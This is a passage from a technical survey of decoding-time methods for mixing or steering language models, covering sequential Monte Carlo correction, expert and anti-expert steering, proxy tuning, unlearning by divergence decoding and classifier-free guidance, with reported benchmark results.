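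Both methods are harder to use for long responses. They can only return responses they have drawn, and the number of draws needed grows roughly as the exponential of the KL divergence between target and proposal. That divergence is 0.032 nats in the two-token example. For a response made of 500 independent copies of the example, it would be 15.8 nats, and the methods would need about seven million draws.

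Sequential Monte Carlo spreads the correction over the course of the generation:

1. Start M partial responses, called particles, with equal weights.
2. Extend each one by a token drawn from q, and multiply its weight by z_t.
3. When the weights become too uneven, draw M particles from the current set with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and make the weights equal again.
4. When every particle has finished, return one with probability proportional to its weight.

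Step 3 drops partial responses on which the models already disagree and copies the others. But the weights reflect only the disagreement so far. In the example, both models give the same first-token probabilities, so a and b have equal weights until the second token.

A model other than q can also propose the tokens. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) gives the weight for a plain product of two models when a third model proposes the tokens. The weight is the product of the two models' probabilities for the token, divided by the third model's probability for it.

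*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it took to generate JSON documents with Llama-3.1-8B and two prompts. The model alone took 0.33 seconds per document, and the uncorrected token-by-token ensemble took 1.93. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 with 75.

A better estimate of F reduces the number of particles needed. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) show this for hard constraints, such as a required output format, in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. A constraint can be treated as a member of the mixture that gives each response either 1 or 0, and F is then the probability under the language model that the rest of the response will satisfy it. Ordinary constrained decoding only blocks tokens after which no valid ending exists, so a model writing JSON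 can keep opening braces until it runs out of tokens. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, which is much simpler, to imitate the language model. They can sum over all of its continuations exactly, and they use these sums to choose tokens. They report that sequential Monte Carlo then approaches the target with significantly fewer particles.

### What the correction changes in practice

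In a small GPT-2 experiment, Chan and colleagues multiplied the distributions that follow the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to find physicists who also write. They scored 200 completions with both the whole-response product and the token-by-token product. The token-by-token product gave too much weight to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Common words such as "a" are likely under both prompts at the first step, so this product favours generic openings even if the two distributions differ on what follows. The team also scored the completions under a single prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. These scores correlated strongly with the whole-response product (0.958) but hardly at all with the token-by-token product (0.090). All 200 completions came from a search guided by the token-by-token product, so the comparison covers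 only texts that score highly under that product.

Kurennoy and colleagues ran the largest test. They trained two versions of Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, one to prefer accurate solutions and the other to prefer short ones. They mixed the two with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the accuracy version, and drew 17 responses at a time for each of 1,319 test problems.

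The recorded values of ρ also give an estimate of how far the token-by-token mixture is from its target, since KL(q‖p) equals the log of the average ρ minus the average of log ρ. A finite sample tends to underestimate this gap, so the estimates of 0.74, 1.64 and 1.33 nats at the three weights can be treated as lower bounds. The two mixtures are clearly different distributions.

The effect on the answers was much smaller. With three draws, Metropolis–Hastings raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points over the uncorrected mixture and shortened responses by 11 to 26 tokens. With 17 draws, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points and responses were 16 to 42 tokens shorter. Three draws increased latency by only 16–20%, because the hardware processed them in a batch, but the number of generated tokens roughly tripled. Importance resampling came within 0.14 points of Metropolis–Hastings, so the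 theoretical advantage made no visible difference here. A majority vote over the same 17 responses returned longer responses but was 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than either method, so it is the better use of the extra samples for a developer who only wants correct answers.

A second experiment mixed a version trained for helpfulness with one trained for harmlessness. With 17 draws, the correction lowered the helpfulness score and raised the harmlessness score. The weighted total fell at two of the three weights, and at the third the change was too small to tell whether it rose or fell. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the whole-response mixture maximizes the weighted reward minus a KL penalty, not the weighted reward alone, and does so only if each model is exactly optimal for its own reward.

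Arzhantsev and colleagues found the smallest effect. Their method samples several reasoning traces from one model and multiplies the answer distributions that the model gives after each trace. They tested the correction on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with four traces from Qwen3-8B, and compared eight particles with one. The sampler redrew its particles 2.7 times per problem on average, so the weights did become uneven. In 62 problems both settings produced usable code:

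- 41 pairs of programs were identical.
- 15 differed only in variable names or imports.
- The other 6 implemented the same logic, according to a manual review.

The correction mostly changed surface form, and Arzhantsev and colleagues kept the decoder that needs less compute. Their mixture combines copies of one model that have all just worked on the same problem, so the copies probably agree on most of what follows. The two GPT-2 prompts lead to quite different texts, so the result may not hold for mixtures whose members differ that much.

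Getting closer to the exact target can also make text worse. Gareev and colleagues studied top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of at least p. With Pythia models, versions normalised once over whole responses did worse in most configurations than the usual versions, which normalise at every step. Gareev and colleagues conclude that the distortion from normalising at every step is an important part of why these methods work.

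### Scoring complete candidates

Another approach combines the models only after generation. One model writes several complete responses, every model scores them, and the scores determine which response to return. The only normaliser needed is a sum over the candidates.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this for a very general mixture, which they call the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool:

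π(y) ∝ exp( Σ_i ω_i s_i(y) )

Each s_i is either a model's log-probability or a reward. The weights ω_i can be any real numbers, including negative ones, and don't have to sum to 1. To sample from the pool approximately, Wang and colleagues draw n candidates from the first model and select one with probability proportional to exp(Σ ω_i s_i − s_1). They subtract s_1 because the candidates already come from that model. This is a soft version of best-of-n sampling, and also importance resampling with the first model as the proposal. The other models only have to score the finished texts, which is much faster than generating them. However, the method can only return a response that the first model wrote, whatever the weights.

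Wang and colleagues fit the weights by gradient ascent on a small set of prompts with known answers. In their first test, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, so they could compute the mixture exactly. They paired it with an artificial reward model whose error rate they could set. LLaVA was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when it gave its most likely answer. When the reward model picked the correct answer less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, the fitted weight on the reward was negative and accuracy went up, because a reward that is usually wrong still helps to rule out answers. Real reward models may not be wrong so consistently, and using negative weights this way requires some questions with known answers.

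A second test pooled four models on GSM8K. Each model in turn generated up to 200 candidates per problem, and all four scored them.

| Model writing the candidates | Its accuracy alone (%) | Weight on Gemma-3-1B | Weight on Qwen2-1.5B | Weight on Qwen3-0.6B | Weight on Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | −0.04 | 2.55 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | −9.44 | −2.36 | 1.94 | 35.0 |
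| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | −3.55 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 4.65 | 6.81 | 6.12 | 8.82 |

Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate model, has the largest weight in every row. The weights look extreme because each score is an average log-probability per token, which keeps response length from dominating the result. For a 200-token response, a weight of 33.9 on the average is the same as an exponent of only 0.17 on Phi's probability for the whole response.

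The pool tended to beat best-of-n selection with any single model's score or with the unweighted sum. Taking the candidate with the highest pooled score did better still. But when Phi-3.5-mini wrote the candidates, every method improved only slightly on that model, so most of the benefit came from using a strong model to choose among a weaker model's answers.

Scoring complete candidates also suits the ARC puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule that connects them. Rotating or recolouring a puzzle doesn't change its logic, so a single model can score the same answer from several views, and multiplying the scores favours answers that do well in all of them. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) applies Hinton's products of experts to these puzzles.

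### Products against averages

Most earlier ensembles of language models averaged next-token probabilities. A linear mixture over complete responses instead draws each response from one randomly chosen member, so the accuracy of its samples is the weighted average of the members' accuracies and can't exceed that of the best member. However, the single most likely answer under the mixture can still be better than either member's most likely answer.

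A product has no such limit. Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 0.4. One gives 0.5 to the first wrong answer and 0.1 to the second, and the other does the reverse. With exponents ½ and ½, the normalized product gives the correct answer a probability of 0.47, because the models favor different wrong answers. But if one model is confidently wrong, the product can do worse than the average.

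Chan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a family of combinations that also includes the minimum and maximum of the members' probabilities. They ran pairs of prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, using 10 particles and 100 examples per task. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the figures are the percentage of probability assigned to correct answers.

| Task and model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Product | Minimum | Linear mixture |
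|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting, Llama | 37.1 | 35.9 | 41.2 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| Database queries, Llama | 36.8 | 36.9 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 39.3 |
| JSON, Llama | 83.3 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 72.1 | 73.6 | 78.1 | 76.5 | 73.4 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 66.8 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K, Phi | 15.4 | 5.3 | 33.1 | 28.4 | 3.9 |
| MMLU, Llama | 45.5 | 58.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 49.7 |

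The product beat the linear mixture in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and model and tied in the other. It beat the better of the two prompts in only 8 of the 15, and never on MMLU. The product is therefore the safer way to combine two prompts when nobody knows which is better, but a developer who can find the better prompt will often do as well using it alone.

The linear column also shows how accurate the sampler is, because the exact value must equal the average of the two prompts' values. For Llama's database queries that average is 36.9, but the sampler gave 39.3. For Phi on GSM8K it is 10.4, and the sampler gave 3.9. These errors are comparable in size to some of the product's gains.

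The correction did matter for one model, Phi-4, on word sorting. The token-by-token product scored 26.2%, the same as the better prompt alone, and the product with sequential Monte Carlo scored 28.5%. Chan and colleagues found that for the product and the minimum, closer approximations to the target mostly had higher accuracy. For the linear mixture the relationship was weak, as expected, since its exact accuracy is fixed at the average.

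Models from different families usually have different vocabularies, so their next-token distributions are over different sets of tokens. Chan and colleagues convert each model to predict one byte at a time, so that all the models share an alphabet. The conversion is slow, and generating a JSON document with 10 particles took 76 to 155 seconds. Chijiwa and colleagues instead reduce each model to the largest vocabulary that all of them share, without changing the distribution over texts. They report that ensembles over this shared vocabulary are about as accurate as byte-level ones and run faster.

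## Steering with an expert and an anti-expert model

Decoding-time realignment needs a trained version of the base model itself. A closely related rule takes its direction from two other models, which can be much smaller than the base model. The expert m⁺ imitates text with a desired property, and the anti-expert m⁻ imitates text that lacks it. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the next token comes from

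softmax( z + α (z⁺ − z⁻) )

where α sets the strength of the steering. Since adding logits multiplies probabilities, this is a token-by-token geometric mixture:

p(v) ∝ b(v) · ( m⁺(v) / m⁻(v) )^α

The exponents are 1 on the base model, α on the expert and −α on the anti-expert. They sum to 1 for every α, but as with other extrapolations, this does not limit how far the mixture can move from the base model where the expert and the anti-expert disagree.

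Using the base model as the anti-expert gives b^(1−α) · (m⁺)^α, which is decoding-time realignment with λ = α. Using the base model as the expert gives b^(1+α) · (m⁻)^(−α), which extrapolates away from the anti-expert.

### The log-ratio as a reward for each token

Let the reward for choosing token v be r(v) = log( m⁺(v)/m⁻(v) ), and let π be the next-token distribution that maximises E_π[r] − β KL(π‖b). By the general result for KL-penalised rewards, π is proportional to b(v) exp(r(v)/β) = b(v) · (m⁺(v)/m⁻(v))^(1/β). This is the steering rule with β = 1/α, so α has the same role as reward strength. Along the KL curve from earlier, each extra nat of divergence from b raises the average log-ratio by 1/α, so the gain per nat shrinks as steering gets stronger.

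Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived the rule by starting from distributions over whole responses. They tilted a larger base model's distribution by the implicit reward of a small fine-tuned model, the log-ratio between its probabilities and those of the model before tuning. Like decoding-time realignment, their method normalises at every token instead of once over whole responses.

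This step leaves out a token's effect on later rewards. Suppose a reply is an opening word, "Well" or "Look", followed by one more word. All three models give each opening a probability of 0.5. The base model continues politely 90% of the time after "Well" but only 10% of the time after "Look". The expert is polite 80% of the time after either opening, and the anti-expert 20%. At α = 1, the token-by-token rule uses each opening half the time, because the expert and anti-expert give it the same probability and its reward is therefore zero. With this rule, 82% of replies are polite. The whole-response mixture opens with "Well" 85% of the time, because polite continuations incur a smaller KL penalty there, and 94% of its replies are polite. The average reward minus the KL penalty is 0.75 for the whole-response mixture and 0.41 for the token-by-token rule.

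### Toxicity and sentiment with GPT-2

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the rule in *DEXPERTS* as a product of experts for controlling generated text. Their base model was GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned the expert and the anti-expert from GPT-2 models of three sizes, using public comments that human annotators had rated for toxicity. They fine-tuned the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic.

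For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens at α = 2, and an automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored them for toxicity. The table gives the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic. Perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model measures fluency, and lower is better. GeDi is an earlier steering method that uses language models to estimate how likely each next token is to lead to toxic text.

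| Model | Probability of a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 0.118 | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.4 |

The expert alone is barely less toxic than GPT-2, so most of the benefit comes from the ratio. The "anti-expert only" row uses the base model as the expert, which gives exponents of 3 on the base model and −2 on the anti-expert, and its text is much less fluent. Liu, Sap and colleagues attribute this to a weaker contrast. The base model was trained on web pages and the anti-expert on online comments, so their ratio penalises the style of a comment as well as its toxicity. When the expert is trained on non-toxic comments from the same source, the style largely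 cancels.

Human raters also compared single continuations from 120 prompts. They judged the steered model less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, by a margin of 10%, and equally fluent. The margin looks small beside the table because most single continuations from GPT-2 are harmless. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to match GeDi on toxicity. As with most steering methods, the same arithmetic can weaken a model's safety training.

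For sentiment, Liu, Sap and colleagues trained the pair on fewer than 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative movie reviews and used α = 3.2. On neutral prompts, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 94%. Setting α to −3.2, which swaps the roles of the two models, lowered it to 4%. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, 36% of the mixture's continuations were positive. The positive expert alone reached 44% on these prompts, but it turned almost every text towards movies, so its text had a perplexity of 64, compared with 46 for the mixture.

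They also varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 and found a smooth trade-off between sentiment and fluency. They chose 3.2 because above that value, further losses in fluency brought smaller gains in control. The exchange rate of 1/α predicts these diminishing returns, although fluency was measured by perplexity under another model, which only roughly approximates divergence from the base.

### Transferring a small model's tuning to a large one

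The expert can also be a small tuned model, with the same model before tuning as the anti-expert. The ratio of their probabilities then gives the effect of tuning, and the rule applies this effect to a large untuned model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) call this proxy tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They used α = 1 and needed only the large model's output probabilities, not its weights. They steered the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base models, with the 7-billion-parameter chat model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert.

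The table shows the results for 70 billion parameters. For the two code benchmarks in the last rows, the expert was a 7-billion-parameter model further trained on Python.

| Test (%) | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
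| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| CodexEval, solved within 10 tries | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000, solved within 10 tries | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models, averaged over the first five rows, and 91% at 13B. These averages make the method look better than it is, because much of the gap comes from the untuned model not responding to instructions at all. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap. On GSM8K, where the large model's extra ability matters most, proxy tuning closed only 53%.

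On code, the proxy-tuned models usually failed to beat the small expert. We can rewrite the mixture as m⁺ · (b/m⁻), the small tuned model multiplied by the ratio of a large pretrained model to a small one. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that general pretraining at a larger scale adds little once a model has specialised in code. But the 70B model trained directly on code solved 89% of CodexEval, so scale does help in a way that this ratio doesn't capture.

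Mitchell and colleagues had already used the same formula, under the name emulated fine-tuning, to study what each stage of training contributes. They combined small and large versions of Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Combining a large pretrained model with a small model's fine-tuning gave nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from using a large tuned model instead of a small tuned one. Combining a small pretrained model with a large model's fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness. This suggests that the base factor contributes most of the knowledge and the ratio most of the behaviour.

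The ratio can also transfer knowledge. Liu, Han and colleagues trained a 7B model on news articles about the questions in a current-affairs quiz and used it to steer GPT-3.5, whose interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the expert alone scored 37.2%. The change that training makes to a weaker model can therefore be useful even when that model's answers are worse. The gain is small, however, and the articles came from searches on the test questions.

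### Tests on newer models

Tuning for long reasoning is a harder test, because a model has to backtrack and check itself over thousands of tokens. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on long solutions from its R1 model. The anti-expert was the same small model before that training.

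| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | MATH, hardest level (%) | GPQA (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small expert, 1.5B | 16.2 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 36.2 |
| Base model, 32B | 14.6 | 8.3 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 |
| Mixture, α = 1 | 22.5 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 54.1 |
| 32B model tuned on long solutions from R1 | 45.8 | 35.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 75.4 |

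The first four tests are competition mathematics, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The mixture beat both of its main components on every test, with a relative gain of 21.5% over the base model's average score. But it closed only 30% of the gap to the 32B model tuned on R1's solutions, and 45% of the gap to a 32B model tuned on 1,000 examples. Proxy tuning recovers much less of the benefit of direct tuning here than it did for chat behaviour.

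Zhang and colleagues also used the small Qwen pair to steer Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models, after matching each token to its closest equivalent in the other vocabulary. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose for all three, by up to 25.9 percentage points. A pair trained with reinforcement learning gave smaller gains, raising a 32B reasoning model from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024, which is only four more correct answers out of 240 attempts.

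They then trained the expert against the base model's mistakes. The training data, all from mathematics, paired each model's correct answers with the other's wrong answers. The relative gain over the base model rose from 21.5% to 24.2%, but the programming score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%.

### Removing knowledge of later events

An expert that lacks some knowledge can help remove that knowledge from a large model. Divergence decoding, Merchant and Levy's forecasting method from the first section, does this with an anti-expert trained on the text the large model should forget and an expert trained on the text it should retain.

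They tested it on mergers that Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, had memorised. From 294 large deals they kept 41 that this model usually recalled and the 4-billion-parameter version usually did not. They split these into two sets and used each in turn as the set to forget. The prompt set the date to the end of the year before a deal and asked which companies the buyer might consider acquiring. Steering significantly reduced how often the model named the actual target. General ability hardly changed, with MMLU accuracy falling from 77.9% to 77.6% at α = 2.

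In another test, Gemma had to pick airline stocks. The anti-expert learned from accounts of Southwest's and United's results in 2014–2016, and the expert from accounts of 2022–2024. The steered model relied less on the airlines' old reputations. Both tests show that the method suppresses specific knowledge, but they don't show that the resulting forecasts match those of a model that never had that knowledge.

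That difference matters for a backtest, in which a trading strategy runs on historical data. In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) give the example of a recession that forecasters at the time considered 20% likely. An oversteered model would give it less than 20%, a bias in the opposite direction. They therefore compared steered models with models never trained on the text to be forgotten, using two standard benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE. The match was closest at an α of about 1.5, and across a broad range of settings the steered models were statistically indistinguishable from fully retrained ones. The method clearly beat earlier ones on TOFU, which asks longer and more complex questions. On MUSE it was only slightly better at removing knowledge, and other methods were better at removing memorised wording.

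For TOFU, the anti-expert learned from both the data to forget and the data to retain, while the expert learned only from the data to retain, so the data to forget was the only planned difference between them. The data to retain is about nine times larger, so an anti-expert trained only on the data to forget would also have received less training than the expert, and the ratio of their probabilities would reflect that.

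### How the ratio goes wrong

The mixture inherits the small models' errors. If a flaw in either one makes the ratio for a token too high by a factor e, the token's weight in the mixture is too high by e^α, while the large model's more accurate probability has an exponent of only 1. Even formatting can cause such errors. Merchant and Levy found that when a small model is likely to write a stock ticker after "1." and the large model is about to write a company name, the ratio at that position can be mostly noise. If only one of the small models shares the large model's format, the difference in format does not cancel in the ratio. They reduced the problem by training the small models on answers that the large model had written.

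A ratio of two tiny probabilities is unstable. Suppose the base model gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in ten thousand, the expert one in a million and the anti-expert one in a billion. Training does little to make such small probabilities accurate, yet the ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1,000. If the other tokens have ratios near 1, sampling from the mixture produces the nonsensical token about 9% of the time at α = 1 and 99% of the time at α = 2. The limit on how much a bounded reward can raise a response's probability does not apply here, because a log-ratio has no upper bound.

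Liu, Sap and colleagues avoided such cases by allowing only tokens with high probability under the base model. But large ratios can also be useful. When Liu, Han and colleagues steered with an expert trained on GSM8K solutions, over 99.7% of the large models' answers put the result after four hash marks, a convention that only the expert had learned. Mitchell and colleagues used a different filter on the regrouped form m⁺ · (b/m⁻), setting b/m⁻ to 1 for tokens with low probability under the small tuned model. These tokens therefore kept the small tuned model's probability before normalisation. The mildest filter lowered the number of factual errors per prompt from 0.300 to 0.289, and stricter ones raised it to about 0.35.

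A large α can also push the mixture beyond anything the models would write themselves. If the base model, expert and anti-expert are normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0, 1 and −1, the mixture is also normal, with variance 1 and mean 2α. Its mean is 2 at α = 1, already beyond the expert's, and 6.4 at α = 3.2. In a rewriting experiment by Liu, Sap and colleagues, α = −4 turned a sentence about cats playing with yarn into one about cats playing with rotten cereal.

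Steering can make output worse well before the text becomes absurd. As Liu, Han and colleagues raised α from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, answers became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at α = 0.4, probably because stronger steering made the model decline more questions. Merchant and Levy saw a similar tradeoff in an image generator they steered away from certain dog breeds. The unwanted breed appeared in 97% of images without steering, 20% at α = 1 and 1% at α = 5. A model judging image quality preferred the steered images to the originals 38% of the time at α = 1 and 31% at α = 5.

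## Classifier-free guidance in language models

Classifier-free guidance runs one model twice, once with the prompt and once without, whereas steering with an expert and an anti-expert takes two models besides the base model. The method comes from image generation, where Dhariwal and Nichol used a separate classifier to steer a generator in 2021, and Ho and Salimans then removed the need for the classifier. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023).

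### Deriving the rule

Let p(w|c) be the probability of response w given the prompt c, and p(w) its probability without the prompt. Guidance favours responses from which a reader could guess the prompt. It multiplies p(w) by the probability of the prompt given the response, raised to a power γ:

p_γ(w) ∝ p(w) · p(c|w)^γ

Bayes' theorem expresses p(c|w) in terms the model can compute:

p(c|w) = p(c) · p(w|c) / p(w)

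The factor p(c) is the same for every response, so the ratio p(w|c)/p(w) is proportional to how strongly the response suggests the prompt. Substituting this gives the guidance rule:

p_γ(w) ∝ p(w)^(1−γ) · p(w|c)^γ

The rule gives the unprompted model at γ = 0 and the prompted model at γ = 1. Values in between weaken the prompt's influence, and values above 1 strengthen it. For example, at γ = 1.5, a response that the prompt makes four times as likely gains a further factor of two before normalisation.

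The guided distribution is the unprompted model tilted by the reward log p(c|w) at β = 1/γ. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (2026) extends this to rewards for any property of the finished text, with one guidance term for each possible outcome.

Sanchez and colleagues apply the rule to the logits at every token:

ℓ_γ = ℓ_without + γ (ℓ_with − ℓ_without)

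Treating the product of the guided token distributions as equal to the whole-response formula ignores the normaliser at each step. An image generator needs some training without captions before it can run without a prompt, but a language model doesn't, because its training text can start anywhere.

The unprompted run can be replaced by a run with a different prompt, called a negative prompt, whose distribution takes the place of p(w) in the formula. Image generators often use a negative prompt such as "bad quality, deformed". In a chatbot, the negative prompt can be the default system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation, and c can be the same text with one instruction changed. Most of the effect of the shared text then cancels, and γ amplifies the effect of the change.

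### When guidance sharpens

The exponents 1−γ and γ sum to 1, so guidance changes nothing when the prompt has no effect. Otherwise, guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect. The table uses the distribution b from the first section as the prompted model's next-token distribution and combines it at γ = 2 with two unprompted distributions.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) | KL from prompted | KL from unprompted |
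|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 0 | – |
| Unprompted, flat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | – | 0 |
| Guided with the flat one | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Unprompted, peaked | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.85 | – | 0 |
| Guided with the peaked one | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

Dividing by a flat distribution has no effect, so the first guided distribution is the squared b from the first section, which is sharper than b. In the second case, the prompt spreads probability away from A, and guidance spreads it further, which raises the entropy.

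For γ slightly above 1, the change in entropy is approximately

−(γ − 1) · Cov( log p(v|c), log[ p(v|c)/p(v) ] )

where the covariance is over tokens v drawn from the prompted model. Guidance therefore sharpens when the tokens that the prompt makes more likely are also the ones that the prompted model ranks highest. This is probably the usual case, since a prompt mostly narrows down what can come next.

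Sanchez and colleagues measured the effect of guidance on Falcon-7B, an open base model, using 32,902 prompts. Guidance lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7. It also changed which tokens were likely, so its effect is not the same as lowering the temperature. The smallest sets of tokens that held 90% of the probability with and without guidance shared only about half their tokens.

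### Experiments with GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA

Sanchez and colleagues compared γ = 1 (no guidance) with γ = 1.5 on nine benchmarks, using 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. For the unprompted run, they kept only the last token of the prompt. The table shows percent accuracy for three of the models at both settings.

| Benchmark | Pythia-12B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|
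| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 70.4 → 80.6 | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 87.7 → 91.9 | 66.3 → 75.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 |
| ARC, easy set (school science) | 64.1 → 72.6 | 52.5 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 84.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 67.6 → 67.8 | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 33.4 → 32.1 | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| WinoGrande (resolving references) | 65.0 → 63.4 | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

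With guidance, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the previous best LAMBADA score without worked examples, which was 77.9% by Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Guidance lowered the WinoGrande scores of all 15 models and gave mixed results on the harder ARC questions. Sanchez and colleagues name these two benchmarks as exceptions and say they don't know why. Guidance also lowered BoolQ and TriviaQA scores for all four LLaMA models, so there are more exceptions than their summary suggests.

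Because guidance runs the model twice, they also compared it with using a model twice the size. The difference was not significant on five of the nine tasks. Of the other four, guidance did better on two and the larger model did better on two.

The effect on longer outputs depended on γ. On mathematical word problems, mild guidance raised both accuracy and the share of reasoning chains that ended in a readable answer. Strong guidance still gave readable answers, but accuracy fell. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the smallest CodeGen model solved 11.0% of tasks on the first try without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. With 100 tries per task, it solved 22.0% without guidance, 20.1% at γ = 1.1 and 17.6% at γ = 2. With guidance, the model failed every try on many tasks it had occasionally solved without it, as one would expect if guidance removes unlikely answers.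 The published results for the two larger CodeGen models are identical at every setting, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

The last experiment used negative prompts in a chatbot, GPT4All. The negative prompt was the default system prompt, and the actual prompt changed one instruction, for example to "write a sad response". For random combinations of 25 system prompts and 46 user prompts, Sanchez and colleagues generated one answer without guidance and one with γ between 1 and 6. In a blind comparison, 71 people cast 611 votes on which answer followed the system prompt better. The preference for guided answers peaked at γ = 3, where they received 75% of the votes. Relevance to the user's question did not drop until γ reached 4. With only about 100 votes for each of the six values of γ, the location of the peak is uncertain. The best γ was probably higher here than in the benchmarks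 because the two prompts were so similar that they gave most tokens nearly the same probability.

### System prompts with several rules

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested guidance as one way to make models obey system prompts. The real system prompts they collected contain an average of 5.1 rules, and models often break some of them. Their main benchmark has 239 handwritten test cases and 504 that try to distract the model with unrelated tasks, all based on 14 real system prompts. GPT-4o judged the responses and agreed with the researchers' labels in 94% of a sample.

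The negative prompt was the same prompt without the system prompt. A plausibility threshold of 0.1, an idea from contrastive decoding, excluded tokens to which the model assigned low probability. This guards against the unstable ratios of tiny probabilities described in the previous section. The threshold brought modest gains over guidance alone.

Guidance improved the scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most of the benchmarks. It made little or no difference on a benchmark that tests simple rules against users who try to get around them, even with a negative prompt that left out only the detailed rules. It also did little for a version of Llama that Mu and colleagues had already trained with DPO to follow system prompts. They suggest that guidance amplifies whatever mechanism a model already has for prioritizing the system prompt, in which case the DPO model may have had little left to amplify.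 Their main comparison reports the strongest configuration for each benchmark, which probably overstates what a developer would gain from a single fixed setting.

Later methods vary the pair of prompts:

- *Accept or Repair* (2026) describes a family of decoders that make answers follow a supplied passage. The negative prompt leaves the passage out, substitutes a passage from another example, or gives the opposite instruction.
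- *PromptCD* (2026) pairs an instruction that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it.
- *SyRuP* (2026) adds a learned reward for following the system prompt, and considers only the k tokens that the prompted model ranks highest.
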